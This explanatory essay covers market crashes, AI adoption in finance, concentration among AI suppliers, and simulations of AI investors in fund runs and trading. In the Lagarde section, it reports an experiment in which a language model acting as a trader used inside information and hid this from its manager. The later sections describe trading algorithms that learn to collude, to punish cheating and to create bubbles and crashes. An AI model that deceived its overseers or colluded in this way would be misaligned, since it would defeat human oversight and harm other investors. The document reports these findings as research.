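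The high-frequency traders and the slower market-makers could absorb very little of a large sale. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market-makers never more than 1,500. In the minutes around the crash, long-term sellers sold roughly 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the difference.

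Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the high-frequency traders had changed their behaviour. They measured second by second how each group's holdings moved with prices on normal days, and checked whether that relationship changed as prices fell. They found almost no change for the high-frequency traders, but a clear one for the slower market-makers. The high-frequency traders' share of daily trading fell from 34% to 29%.

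High-frequency traders could do damage in an unusual market without changing their behaviour. They habitually sell just before the price drops. Over the three ordinary days, they made 34% of the sales that executed against a waiting buy order, but 55% of the last 100 such sales before a fall in the best bid and 15% of the first 100 after it. This costs slower traders a little on a calm day, but on 6 May few waiting buyers remained. Shortly before the pause, as the price fell steeply, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

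The economists' wording changed as they revised the paper. In the 2011 version they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it more violent. In the 2014 version they wrote that these traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the summary of the final version they wrote only that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change. These statements are compatible, but the statistical test supports the last most directly. Prices and holdings affect each other, so the test cannot separate cause from effect.

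The flash crash shows that variety among systems does not by itself make a financial system safe, because programs with different purposes can destabilise a market through their interaction. The seller's program was set to sell a fixed number of contracts, while the fast traders aimed to hold almost none. Arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares, where safety checks led other firms to stop trading. The programs did not have to copy each other or share a model for this to happen, because each reacted to volume or prices that the others had helped to produce.

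The variety was incomplete, though, because the high-frequency traders all kept within tight limits and many firms had set their systems to stop after large price moves. Part of the withdrawal was therefore correlated. Variety also helped to end the crash, because investors with longer horizons were willing to buy when the fast traders were not.

### Was the selling program to blame?

Nanex, a market data company, argued that the Waddell & Reed program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which puts less pressure on the price than selling at whatever buyers will pay. But the economists Menkveld and Yueshen obtained Waddell & Reed's trading records and found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price.

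A better reason for doubt is that the program sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the pause, and the rest while the price was recovering. The method that Kyle and Obizhaeva applied to the 1987 crash predicts that this order would lower the price by less than 1%, but the price fell by about 5%. They cite the unusual speed of the selling as a likely reason for the gap. The order was probably necessary for the crash, but its effect depended on who else was willing to trade at that moment.

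In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the E-mini's order book to the millisecond. They found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation that a large, badly executed order set off the crash in an already unsettled market. In their simulation, the risk of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up waiting orders to long-term investors. They also warn that nobody can rerun that afternoon's trading or inspect the programs that took part.

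Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second trading pause deserves as much credit for the recovery as it usually gets. Reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began arriving late at about the time the crash started, so traders were seeing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and the market recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and returned once they could tell which prices were stale. However, the pause may have been what allowed the data to catch up, and the delay could simply have been a symptom of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary.

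### Navinder Sarao's false orders

In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini order book, at least three price steps above the best offer, and prevented them from being filled by moving them whenever the market moved.

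The program ran for over four hours on 6 May. Its orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). It changed them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. Investigators missed this in 2010. According to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015), James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, later said they had the entire order book but did not look for spoofing.

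Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He accepted penalties of more than $38 million and admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. An admission in a settlement is poor evidence of what his orders caused, though it is good evidence of what he did. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether order imbalances as far from the current price as Sarao's predict later prices, and found little or no relationship. Sarao had also switched the program off at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he manipulated the same market on other days when no crash occurred.

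These findings make it unlikely that he was the main cause, but they do not clear him entirely. Some programs may have treated the false orders as a warning signal and stopped buying, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now rule this out. If so, his effect on the market, like that of other participants, depended on how other firms' software reacted.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

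Two years later, a program that really was faulty ran for 45 minutes but disrupted the market much less. Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 its staff installed new code for sending out customers' orders, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained a function unused since 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

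From the opening on 1 August, the server kept trading for orders it had already filled. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and a short position of $3.15 billion in others. The account where these positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Before the opening, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. While searching for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers malfunction too.

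Knight lost more than $460 million. Outside investors rescued it within days, and the next year it merged with GETCO, another trading firm. The error also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half of the trades. But the disturbance did not spread beyond those stocks, and it ended when Knight's program stopped.

Part of the difference lies in what Knight traded. Its purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out, so they put little pressure on the market as a whole, like the market-neutral funds' trades in 2007. Other firms also gained by selling to Knight whenever it paid too much, and the loss came out of Knight's capital. If Knight had failed before paying for its trades, those firms might have lost money too.

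Waddell & Reed's program sold faster when others traded more, which allowed a feedback loop between its sales and their trading. Knight's server kept sending orders regardless of what others did.

The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's error. Waddell & Reed could have limited its selling with a minimum price or a longer timetable. But testing its program alone would not have revealed how other firms' programs would respond to the volume, and no firm in the market had access to all the programs.

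## How AI spread through banks and fund managers, and the supplier cut-off of June 2026

Unlike the programs that sold shares in the crashes of 1987 and 2010, most of the AI that banks and fund managers have adopted in recent years has no authority to trade. It drafts documents, writes code and answers customers, and a person usually decides what to do with the results. Surveys count all of this as use, so reported adoption can be high even when firms delegate very few decisions to AI.

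### Widespread use, little authority

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, gave recent European figures on 1 October 2026 in a speech titled *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 2026). She was speaking to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. The first two rows of the table come from ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026), a Portuguese report of the speech. The other rows come from a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

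| Group | What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant euro area banks | Use of generative AI | nearly 90% |
| Asset managers | Autonomous or semi-autonomous authority for AI over investment recommendations or trades | 5% |
| British financial firms | Use of any AI | 75% |
| AI applications at British firms | Fully autonomous decisions | 2% |

The ECB directly supervises significant banks, most of which are large. A bank of that size has thousands of employees, and it may count as an AI user even if only one team uses a language model to summarise reports.

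The 5% is a share of managers, and the share of assets they manage could be much larger or smaller. It probably leaves out managers whose staff approve nearly everything the computer suggests, which can also amount to delegation. People are badly placed to challenge advice from a system they do not understand, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that about half of the firms in the British survey only partly understood the AI they used.

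For the following three years, British firms mainly planned to use AI to improve internal processes, support customers and fight financial crime. AI was still rarely used to manage credit risk, although some lenders used older machine-learning methods to screen and score applicants and set loan prices. Insurers, by contrast, widely used AI models to price policies. *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026) lists compliance, call centres and back-office work as the early uses in the United States. Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, expects the next generation of models to be used in more of the work that involves clients and markets.

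American survey data also show more AI use in finance than in manufacturing, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), which reports on an ECB study published in November 2026. The study warns against comparing surveys directly, and two European results show why. Eurostat found that about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025. An ECB survey found at least moderate use at 38% of euro area firms at the end of 2025, according to Eunews' *Lagarde warns of an AI "bubble"* (2026). Only 7% of firms in the ECB survey reported significant use. The ECB's 38% is higher than Eurostat's figure even though it excludes firms with less than moderate use, presumably because the surveys covered different firms and defined use differently.

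Lagarde said that the 5% might rise. She cited an experiment in which a language model playing a trader used inside information and hid this from its manager, and another in which trading programs learned to collude without communicating. Even a small share might matter. In the Atlanta Fed's panel discussion *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky described a simulated market that began to move in step once adaptive AI made up about 6% of it. He called this work purely experimental, and a share of a market is not the same as a share of asset managers.

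### Does machine learning do most American share trading?

The figure of 60% to 70% often given for machine learning's share of American stock trading looks more like an estimate for algorithmic trading in general. That broader category includes programs that follow fixed rules without learning from data, such as portfolio insurance and the Waddell & Reed selling program of 2010.

Cook draws the same distinction between hard-coded algorithms, which are fast but rigid, and systems that learn from experience and can adapt to current conditions. The Bank of England found in 2025 that trading models in which AI acts autonomously did not yet appear to be widely deployed. A year later Kedrosky still described AI's presence in the market as relatively small. If the claim meant that AI decides most trades, it would be hard to reconcile with either statement.

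Much algorithmic trading combines hand-written rules with machine learning, however. Firms that trade by rules in busy markets already use decision trees, an established machine-learning method, to improve the forecasts behind their strategies. Their trades then depend on machine learning even if a programmer wrote the rule that sends the order. The Bank also cites an International Monetary Fund finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. Patents indicate where firms are doing research, but they do not measure how many trades depend on it. Without a source that separates these categories, it is safer to read the 60% to 70% as a figure for algorithmic trading.

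### How one firm's adoption puts pressure on others

Cost is one reason a firm may have to respond to a competitor's AI even if it doubts that the technology is worth the money. Suppose an AI system costs $20 million a year to build and run. A manager with $200 billion of assets would spend 0.01% of them on the system and could recover that through slightly lower staff costs, while a manager with $2 billion would spend 1%, probably more than it charges its clients. If the large manager then cuts its fees, the small one has to find savings too, and it can only afford AI by renting it from a supplier that spreads the cost over many customers.

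Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, told the Atlanta Fed panel that these fixed costs may give an advantage to the firms that invest first. He also described a conflict between speed and accuracy. Suppose a careful fund spends two days studying a company's results and concludes that the shares should rise 4%. If fast programs have already pushed them up 3% on the headline numbers, only 1% is left for the fund, but its research costs the same. The fund can still profit when the programs have misread the results, but on average careful research earns less. As more firms trade fast, the others come under more pressure to do the same, an effect called strategic complementarity.

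Foucault and two co-authors found a related change among American share analysts. Over the years, the analysts' short-term earnings forecasts have become more accurate, while their forecasts for two or more years ahead have become less accurate. The researchers connect this with the spread of new kinds of data that help mostly with near-term predictions. If they are right, competition is leading firms to work on the same questions as well as use the same tools.

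Clients add to the pressure by comparing managers. A pension fund that sees one manager fall behind several rivals can move its money, whatever the reason. The manager therefore has reason to worry about being different from its rivals as well as being wrong.

### Failing in company

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, models a manager who protects his reputation by copying another manager's decision, even when his own evidence favors a different one. This differs from an information cascade, in which people copy others because they think the others know something they don't.

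A simplified example shows the mechanism. Two fund managers, Anna and Ben, are each equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and neither they nor their clients know which. Each tests a new AI system before deciding whether to adopt it. Skilled managers all get the same test result, which is right 80% of the time. An unskilled manager's result is no better than a coin toss. The clients later learn whether adopting the system was the right choice. If the clients assume that both managers acted on their own tests, they judge Ben as follows.

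| Outcome | Chance that Ben is skilled, in his clients' view |
|---|---|
| Anna and Ben are both right | 65% |
| Only Ben is right | 53% |
| Anna and Ben are both wrong | 46% |
| Only Ben is wrong | 13% |

The 46% comes from comparing the four combinations of skill, which are equally likely at the start. Both managers are wrong 20% of the time if both are skilled, 10% if only Ben is, 10% if only Anna is and 25% if neither is:

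(0.20 + 0.10) / (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.25) ≈ 46%

Two skilled managers can be unlucky together, so a shared mistake does little damage to either one's reputation. But two skilled managers can never disagree, so a manager who fails alone probably lacks skill.

Suppose that Anna has adopted the system and Ben's test is unfavourable. Their results cancel out, so adopting is as likely to be right as wrong. If Ben refuses, his expected reputation is halfway between 53% and 13%, or 33%. If he adopts, and the clients know that he would have copied Anna whatever his test showed, they learn nothing about him and his reputation stays at 50%, so he adopts. Even if he had further evidence hidden from the clients, he would have to be about 92% sure that Anna was wrong before refusing was better for his reputation.

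The example ignores bonuses and concern for the clients' money, both of which would give Ben more reason to use his own judgement. It also assumes that skilled managers make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a wrong decision would leave Ben with a 29% chance of being skilled whether or not Anna had made it too, and he would gain nothing by copying her. The assumption of shared mistakes seems reasonable for AI, because the people who evaluate these systems read the same test results and watch the same suppliers' demonstrations.

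Evidence from fund management supports the general idea. The economists Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found in 1999 that younger American mutual fund managers, whose jobs depended more on their recent results, held more conventional portfolios than older ones. Their study is about choosing shares, so it cannot show why firms adopt AI.

The adoption surveys cannot show whether firms adopted AI because their competitors did, either. Use would also rise if every firm had decided independently that AI had become cheaper and better, which it clearly has. To measure the influence of competitors, a researcher would need to find firms that adopted AI for a reason unrelated to their rivals' prospects, then check whether the rivals followed. Adoption herding plausibly explains part of the rise, but the surveys do not establish how much.

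The same reasoning applies to the choice of supplier, as in the old saying among computer buyers that nobody was ever fired for buying IBM. A bank's technology chief whose AI supplier fails can more easily defend having picked the market leader, as other banks did, than a little-known company. Fixed costs also limit the choice, since few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Lagarde*, reports that the United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing power and Europe 5%.

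### The order of 12 June 2026

A US government order in June 2026 showed how suddenly customers can lose access to an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American AI company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing two of the company's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

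The two products were versions of one model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, and that a smaller group received Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed. The article calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model. An official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

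The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The company replied that the demonstration it saw had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too, according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). This is the company's account, and the government has not published its evidence in comparable detail.

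The directive arrived at 11:21 p.m. Frankfurt time, so most European firms had a weekend to react. Finding where they used the two models could take considerable work, because a company's own software may use a model without any employee logging in to the supplier's website. National Law Review advised companies to search sales platforms, internal tools and code-management systems for connections to the models. Some systems switch automatically to a supplier's latest model, so a firm could have been using Fable 5 without having decided to adopt it.

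Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that both models were back. According to The Brussels Times, Lagarde said in October that the general-purpose model had returned after some weeks but that Mythos 5 remained limited to organisations vetted by the US administration. Both accounts can be true, because Mythos 5 had been restricted from the start. A European bank without US approval regained access only to the general-purpose model.

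Lagarde called the effect on Europe an abrupt cut-off but said it had caused no visible disruption to the financial system. One reason is that the two models were new. Anthropic's system card for them, a document on their abilities and risks, is dated 9 June, so few banks can have come to depend on them by the 12th. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked. The surveys also suggest that most banks were using AI for work that could wait or that staff could do by hand.

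These conditions may not hold next time. An order could cover all of a supplier's models, or arrive after banks have used one of them for years to screen payments. Changing models also takes longer than changing an address in the software, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and a bank has to test the replacement before trusting it with customers' money. If hundreds of firms turn to the same alternative supplier on the same morning, it may not have enough computing capacity for all of them. In the speech, Lagarde concluded from the episode that Europe should build enough AI of its own that nobody elsewhere can cut off its access to vital tools.

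### Different tasks, one point of failure

A central finding of the ECB study *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 18 November 2026), as reported by EconoTimes, is that AI can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, because they depend on a small group of model and cloud suppliers. Institutions that share a supplier can therefore get into trouble together without having anything else in common, whereas the funds of August 2007 lost money together because they held similar shares.

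Some of the sharing is hard to see because AI suppliers have suppliers too. In this invented example, four firms use AI for unrelated work.

| Firm | Task | Model supplier | Cloud company that runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Checking payments for fraud | X | North |
| Small bank | Scoring loan applicants | Y | North |
| Fund manager | Research on companies | X | North |
| Insurer | Handling claims | Z | South |

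A failure at North, the cloud supplier, would stop three of the four firms. A supervisor who asked each firm only for the name of its model supplier would find three suppliers, none with more than half the market, and miss this risk. Cloud services were also the most concentrated layer in the British survey of 2024. The three most frequently named cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of all the cloud suppliers firms named, compared with 44% for models and 33% for data.

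The harm depends on the task. The fund manager can postpone its research for a day, but the large bank must either hold up payments or let them through unchecked, and its customers will notice within minutes. If several banks hold up payments on the same morning, people may suspect that the banks are short of money, so a technical fault could start a run. Nova's *ЕЦБ предупреди, че изкуственият интелект увеличава опасността от мащабни кибератаки* (2026) reports that Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, warned on 16 November that many euro area banks share IT suppliers, so one technical fault or cyberattack could disrupt many of them at once.

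Firms notice an outage quickly, but if a supplier changes a model in a way that makes it slightly worse at some task, they may not notice for months. If that task is lending, many banks that share the supplier could misprice the same risks, as the Bank of England warns, and their behaviour would become correlated.

The ECB study adds that AI can create risk even for a bank that doesn't use it, because banks lend to companies whose businesses AI is changing. Funds are exposed too, because they own shares in these companies. Cook describes a recent American case in which investors began to demand higher interest on the bonds of weaker technology companies after an AI company introduced products that competed with existing software. Worries about loans to software firms also contributed to a wave of withdrawals from business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller businesses.

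Banks can also be exposed to their AI suppliers' finances. Lagarde told the European Parliament in September that global stock market value was concentrated in relatively few AI-related companies, whose debts were rising fast. A bank could depend on one of these companies for software and also hold its bonds. If the company got into financial trouble, the bank might lose money on the bonds and risk losing the software service at the same time.

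### The case for sharing a supplier

Sharing suppliers may still be safer than having every bank run its own AI, which many would do badly. A large supplier can employ security specialists that a small bank cannot afford, sees attacks on thousands of customers and can correct a flaw for all of them at once. For example, if 50 banks would each lose four days a year to faults in their own systems but only one day with a shared supplier, sharing would cut the total from 200 lost bank-days to 50.

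Recent advances in cyberattacks strengthen this argument. Lagarde cited a simulated 32-step attack in which models released in late 2025 completed about a third of the steps and the latest ones completed all of them. According to the European Systemic Risk Board, the time between the first use of a software flaw and large-scale automated attacks could shrink from weeks to hours. Banks must test a fix before they install it in an essential service, while attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it. The Board therefore expects attackers to have the advantage in the short and medium term. Small banks with few technicians would presumably suffer most.

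But a supplier that can correct a flaw for all its customers at once can also spread a mistake to all of them. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at banks and airlines. The computers failed because they all ran the same security software, not because anyone had attacked them. The 50 lost bank-days in the example likewise fall on a single day, when no customer can turn to another bank.

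Good security also doesn't protect against some kinds of supplier failure. Anthropic's computers were working normally during the cut-off on 12 June, and a bankruptcy or a court order could have the same effect. Concentration also makes the supplier harder to discipline. ECB economists warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI from a few suppliers could increase too-big-to-fail problems, in which everyone depends so heavily on a company that the authorities cannot let it collapse (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, *The rise of artificial intelligence*).

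A bank can keep the benefits of a large supplier by having a tested replacement ready. The Bank of England says open-source models work against concentration. A bank that downloads such a model and runs it on its own computers can keep using it after a supplier closes or a government blocks access, but the bank becomes responsible for the model's security. Using open-source models does not make banks' decisions more varied, since they could all download the same model and share its errors.

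Backups cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and Scharfstein and Stein's argument about reputation implies that managers have little incentive to pay for them. A bank can blame the supplier if it loses its AI on the same day as all its competitors, but if it spends heavily on a backup, it looks inefficient beside them until the day it needs it. Each bank's preparation would also help the others by keeping payments moving and calming depositors, but that benefit doesn't appear in the bank's own accounts. Left to themselves, banks will therefore probably buy less protection than the financial system needs.

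## A run on a mutual fund, played by two kinds of AI

Few asset managers yet let an AI system decide when to pull money out, so evidence on how such systems would behave in a run comes mostly from simulations. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had two kinds of AI play investors in the same mutual fund. One kind learned by trial and error, and the other was a language model that read a description of the fund and reasoned about it. When the fund could default, the trial-and-error learners withdrew together even if it was sound. The language models stayed in sound funds, but they split unpredictably when the best choice depended on what other investors did.

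### What an investor gets by staying or leaving

The fund has 50 investors, each with one share worth 1. Thirty of them must decide at the same moment whether to redeem, which means cashing in their share now, or to stay until the fund's investments pay off. The other 20 always stay. Anyone who redeems gets 1. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it must sell 1.25 of them to pay out 1, and those who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors redeem, each of the others receives

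payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

Here θ (theta) measures the fundamentals, the underlying strength of the fund's investments, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose θ is 0.6 and ten other investors redeem. The fund sells 12.5 of its 50 to pay them, and the remaining 37.5 grows by a factor of 1.2 to 45. The 40 investors who stay get 1.125 each, more than the 1 they would have got by redeeming. If 20 others redeem, the fund has 25 left, which grows to 30. The 30 investors who stay get 1 each, the same as if they had redeemed. If more than 20 others redeem, an investor does better to redeem too.

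The table shows the payoff from staying at three levels of θ.

| Other investors who redeem | θ = 0.45 | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 29 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.05 |

Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, because the investments lose money even if everyone stays. Above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77), staying is better even if all 29 others redeem. Between these levels, investors all stay and make a profit if they expect one another to stay, or all redeem and get 1 each if they expect one another to redeem.

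Anand and colleagues also ran a version with default risk, in which the investments double in value with probability θ and otherwise pay nothing. At θ = 0.8, an investor in a fund that nobody leaves has an 80% chance of getting 2 and a 20% chance of getting 0. The average is still 1.6, so an investor who cares only about averages should decide as before.

### Learning from payoffs

The trial-and-error investors used Q-learning. For each level of θ, the algorithm stores one estimate of what staying pays and another of what redeeming pays. After each decision it updates the estimate for the action it took:

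new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff

The 0.1 is the learning rate, the weight on the latest experience. In games where an action affects later rounds, the general formula adds the estimated value of the next situation to the payoff. The redemption game ends after one decision, so it does not need this term.

The algorithm usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes it explores by choosing at random. In the experiment, the chance of exploring started at 100%, fell to 37% after 100,000 practice games and was below 1% after 500,000.

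Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone is staying, and an algorithm's estimate for staying equals the true average of 1.6. The fund then defaults five times in a row.

| | Payoff from staying | New estimate for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.60 |
| First default | 0 | 1.44 |
| Second default | 0 | 1.30 |
| Third default | 0 | 1.17 |
| Fourth default | 0 | 1.05 |
| Fifth default | 0 | 0.94 |

Redeeming always pays 1, so after the fifth default the algorithm switches to redeeming. The chance that any given five games all end in default is only 1 in 3,125, but such a streak is practically certain to occur at some point in such a long training run.

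From then on, the algorithm tries staying only when it explores, which happens about once in 300 games near the end of training. An estimate that is too low can therefore last a long time, while one that is too high is soon corrected because the algorithm keeps staying and seeing the payoffs. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

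The other investors make it harder for an algorithm to correct the mistake of redeeming. A default hits everyone who stayed, so their estimates fall together. If the 29 others have also switched to redeeming, an algorithm that tries staying and succeeds earns only 1.31 instead of 2. Its estimate rises from 0.94 to 0.98, still below 1, so it goes back to redeeming. If the others had stayed, the payoff of 2 would have raised the estimate to 1.05 and corrected the mistake.

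Bad luck does less lasting harm early in training than later, because the algorithm still explores often. In the simulations at θ = 0.8, the investors first learned to stay, then drifted back to redeeming. A higher learning rate made them switch back sooner, and those with the lowest learning rates were still staying when the simulations ended.

### What the two kinds of AI did

Anand and colleagues trained the Q-learning investors in 25 separate runs of 500,000 games each. For the language-model investors, they used R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They sent it a separate request for each of the 30 investors, with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero. They did this three times at each of 25 levels of θ between 0.4 and 1.

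| | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| θ below 0.5 | All redeem | All redeem |
| Middle range, no default risk | All redeem below 0.56, all stay above it | Split |
| θ above 0.76, no default risk | All stay | All stay |
| With default risk | Redeem together up to a θ of about 0.85 | Almost the same as without it |

Without default risk, the Q-learning investors did well. Their switching point of 0.56 is the best choice for an investor who expects each of the others to redeem or stay with equal probability, which is roughly how the others behave early in training. With default risk, they redeemed for 1 at θ = 0.8, although they would have received 1.6 each on average if all had stayed invested.

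The size of the rare losses seems to drive this result. When Anand and colleagues let investors recover 0.75 in a default, and lowered the payoff in good times to keep the average unchanged, the switching point fell by about 0.2 and the needless redemptions above 0.76 disappeared. The switching point rose to about 0.95 in a version where redemption was also risky, because the fund could run out of cash and pay only the first 80% of investors.

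In their written reasoning, the language models calculated the break-even number of redemptions almost exactly, but they differed in what they expected one another to do. At θ = 0.55, some expected everyone to stay because that was best for the group. Others expected everyone to leave, gave both choices equal odds or took the guaranteed 1. The game's rules do not favour any of these views, and tiny numerical differences between requests were enough to make identical models reason differently. Firms that share a model will therefore not always make the same decision. A partial run does less damage than a complete one, but it is harder for a fund or a supervisor to predict.

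The language models behaved more alike when each received a private, slightly inaccurate reading of θ. They all reasoned that the others would redeem if θ was below some threshold, in theory about 0.57, and did the same. The Q-learning investors redeemed too often when the readings were noisy, though less so than under default risk.

The language models may have done well with private readings partly because they recognized the problem from textbooks. The prompt described the readings in the notation of a well-known family of economic games, and the models sometimes named that family in their reasoning. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement without such a description.

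### Collusion among trading algorithms

Q-learning algorithms can also settle on profitable joint behaviour. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators who know what an asset is worth and trade against less informed investors. When the speculators buy more of an underpriced asset, they push up its price and earn less on each unit.

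As a simplified example, suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys 3 units, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18. But each is tempted to buy more, because if one buys 4.5 units while the other buys 3, it earns $20.25 and the other earns only $13.50. When each maximizes its own profit, each buys 4 units and earns $16, which is less than if both had bought 3.

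In markets with little random trading, the simulated algorithms learned to punish cheating. Each kept separate estimates for different past prices. After a moderate price move, they traded cautiously. A large move suggests that somebody has cheated, and after one they all traded aggressively for a while. In the example, cheating gains $2.25 once and then costs $2 in every round of punishment, so two rounds make it unprofitable. The punishment works only if prices are informative enough to reveal cheating.

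In markets with a lot of random trading, the algorithms colluded because of a learning error much like the hot stove effect. An algorithm that buys aggressively loses heavily when random buyers happen to push the price up at the same time. It then lowers its estimate of what aggressive trading earns and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and they call collusion maintained by punishing cheats "artificial intelligence".

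The same learning error can raise or lower the algorithms' profits, depending on whether the action they abandon hurts or helps the others. Aggressive trading hurts rival speculators, so they all gain when they all give it up, whereas staying in a fund helps the other investors, so they all lose when they all leave. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the ECB, calls these outcomes "win-win" and "lose-lose". Only the speculators benefit from their collusion, because it makes markets less liquid and prices less accurate for everyone else.

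Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement or intent, and the Wharton paper rules out both. The objection is strongest for the learning error, where no algorithm punishes another, and Dou and colleagues concede that some earlier research would not call it collusion. But the effect on other investors is similar whether or not it is called collusion, and competition law, which focuses on communication or shared intent, may not cover it.

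Collusion could also threaten stability. According to Goldstein's (2026) slides for an ECB forum, more advanced algorithms that plan ahead learned to create price bubbles by buying together and then caused crashes by selling together.

### How far the game carries over

The hot stove effect depends on the simulated algorithms learning only from the action they took, so that after redeeming they never found out what staying would have paid. Real investors rarely face this restriction, because mutual funds publish their returns, and a system that had redeemed could use them to correct its estimate. The fixed learning rate also matters. Dou and colleagues note that the rate must shrink towards zero for estimates to settle on the true values, but Anand and colleagues kept it at 0.1 in their main experiment.

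More exploration would also reduce the error, but Anand and colleagues consider constant exploration unrealistic because training is costly. A fund could not let a system learn from scratch through 500,000 real decisions, so it would first train the system on simulated or historical data. Testing should then reveal a mistake as obvious as leaving a fund at θ = 0.8. The experiment is good evidence of a flaw in one way of building such systems, but it does not show how common the flaw is in practice.

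The game also leaves out much of what happens in a run. Each investor makes a single all-or-nothing choice without seeing what the others choose, whereas TerraUSD's large holders watched one another for days. No central bank lends to the fund, and no manager can suspend redemptions.

Each simulated fund also had only one kind of AI among its active investors. In a mixed fund, the share of Q-learning investors would matter. At θ = 0.6, if 21 of the 30 active investors were Q-learning algorithms that redeemed because of past defaults, the other nine would do best to redeem too, however well they reasoned. If only ten were such algorithms, the other 20 could profitably stay.

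The language-model results come from one model, and the wording of the prompt affected them. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of a fund and called the choices A and B, fewer investors chose the equivalent of redeeming. The researchers suggest that financial language may bring out caution the model acquired in training. A version that told the story in everyday words gave about the same results as the original.

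Newer models also behave very differently from one another. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven of them in a bank run with 15 depositors and up to 12 rounds. All the depositors in a bank used the same model. As in the middle range of the fund game, the bank could survive if they stayed but might fail if they did not. It failed in 27 of 35 runs. The bank survived all five runs with DeepSeek's model but failed every run with four others, including two GPT models and a Claude model. The exact rates are uncertain with only five runs per model, but the choice of a shared model clearly can decide whether a bank survives.

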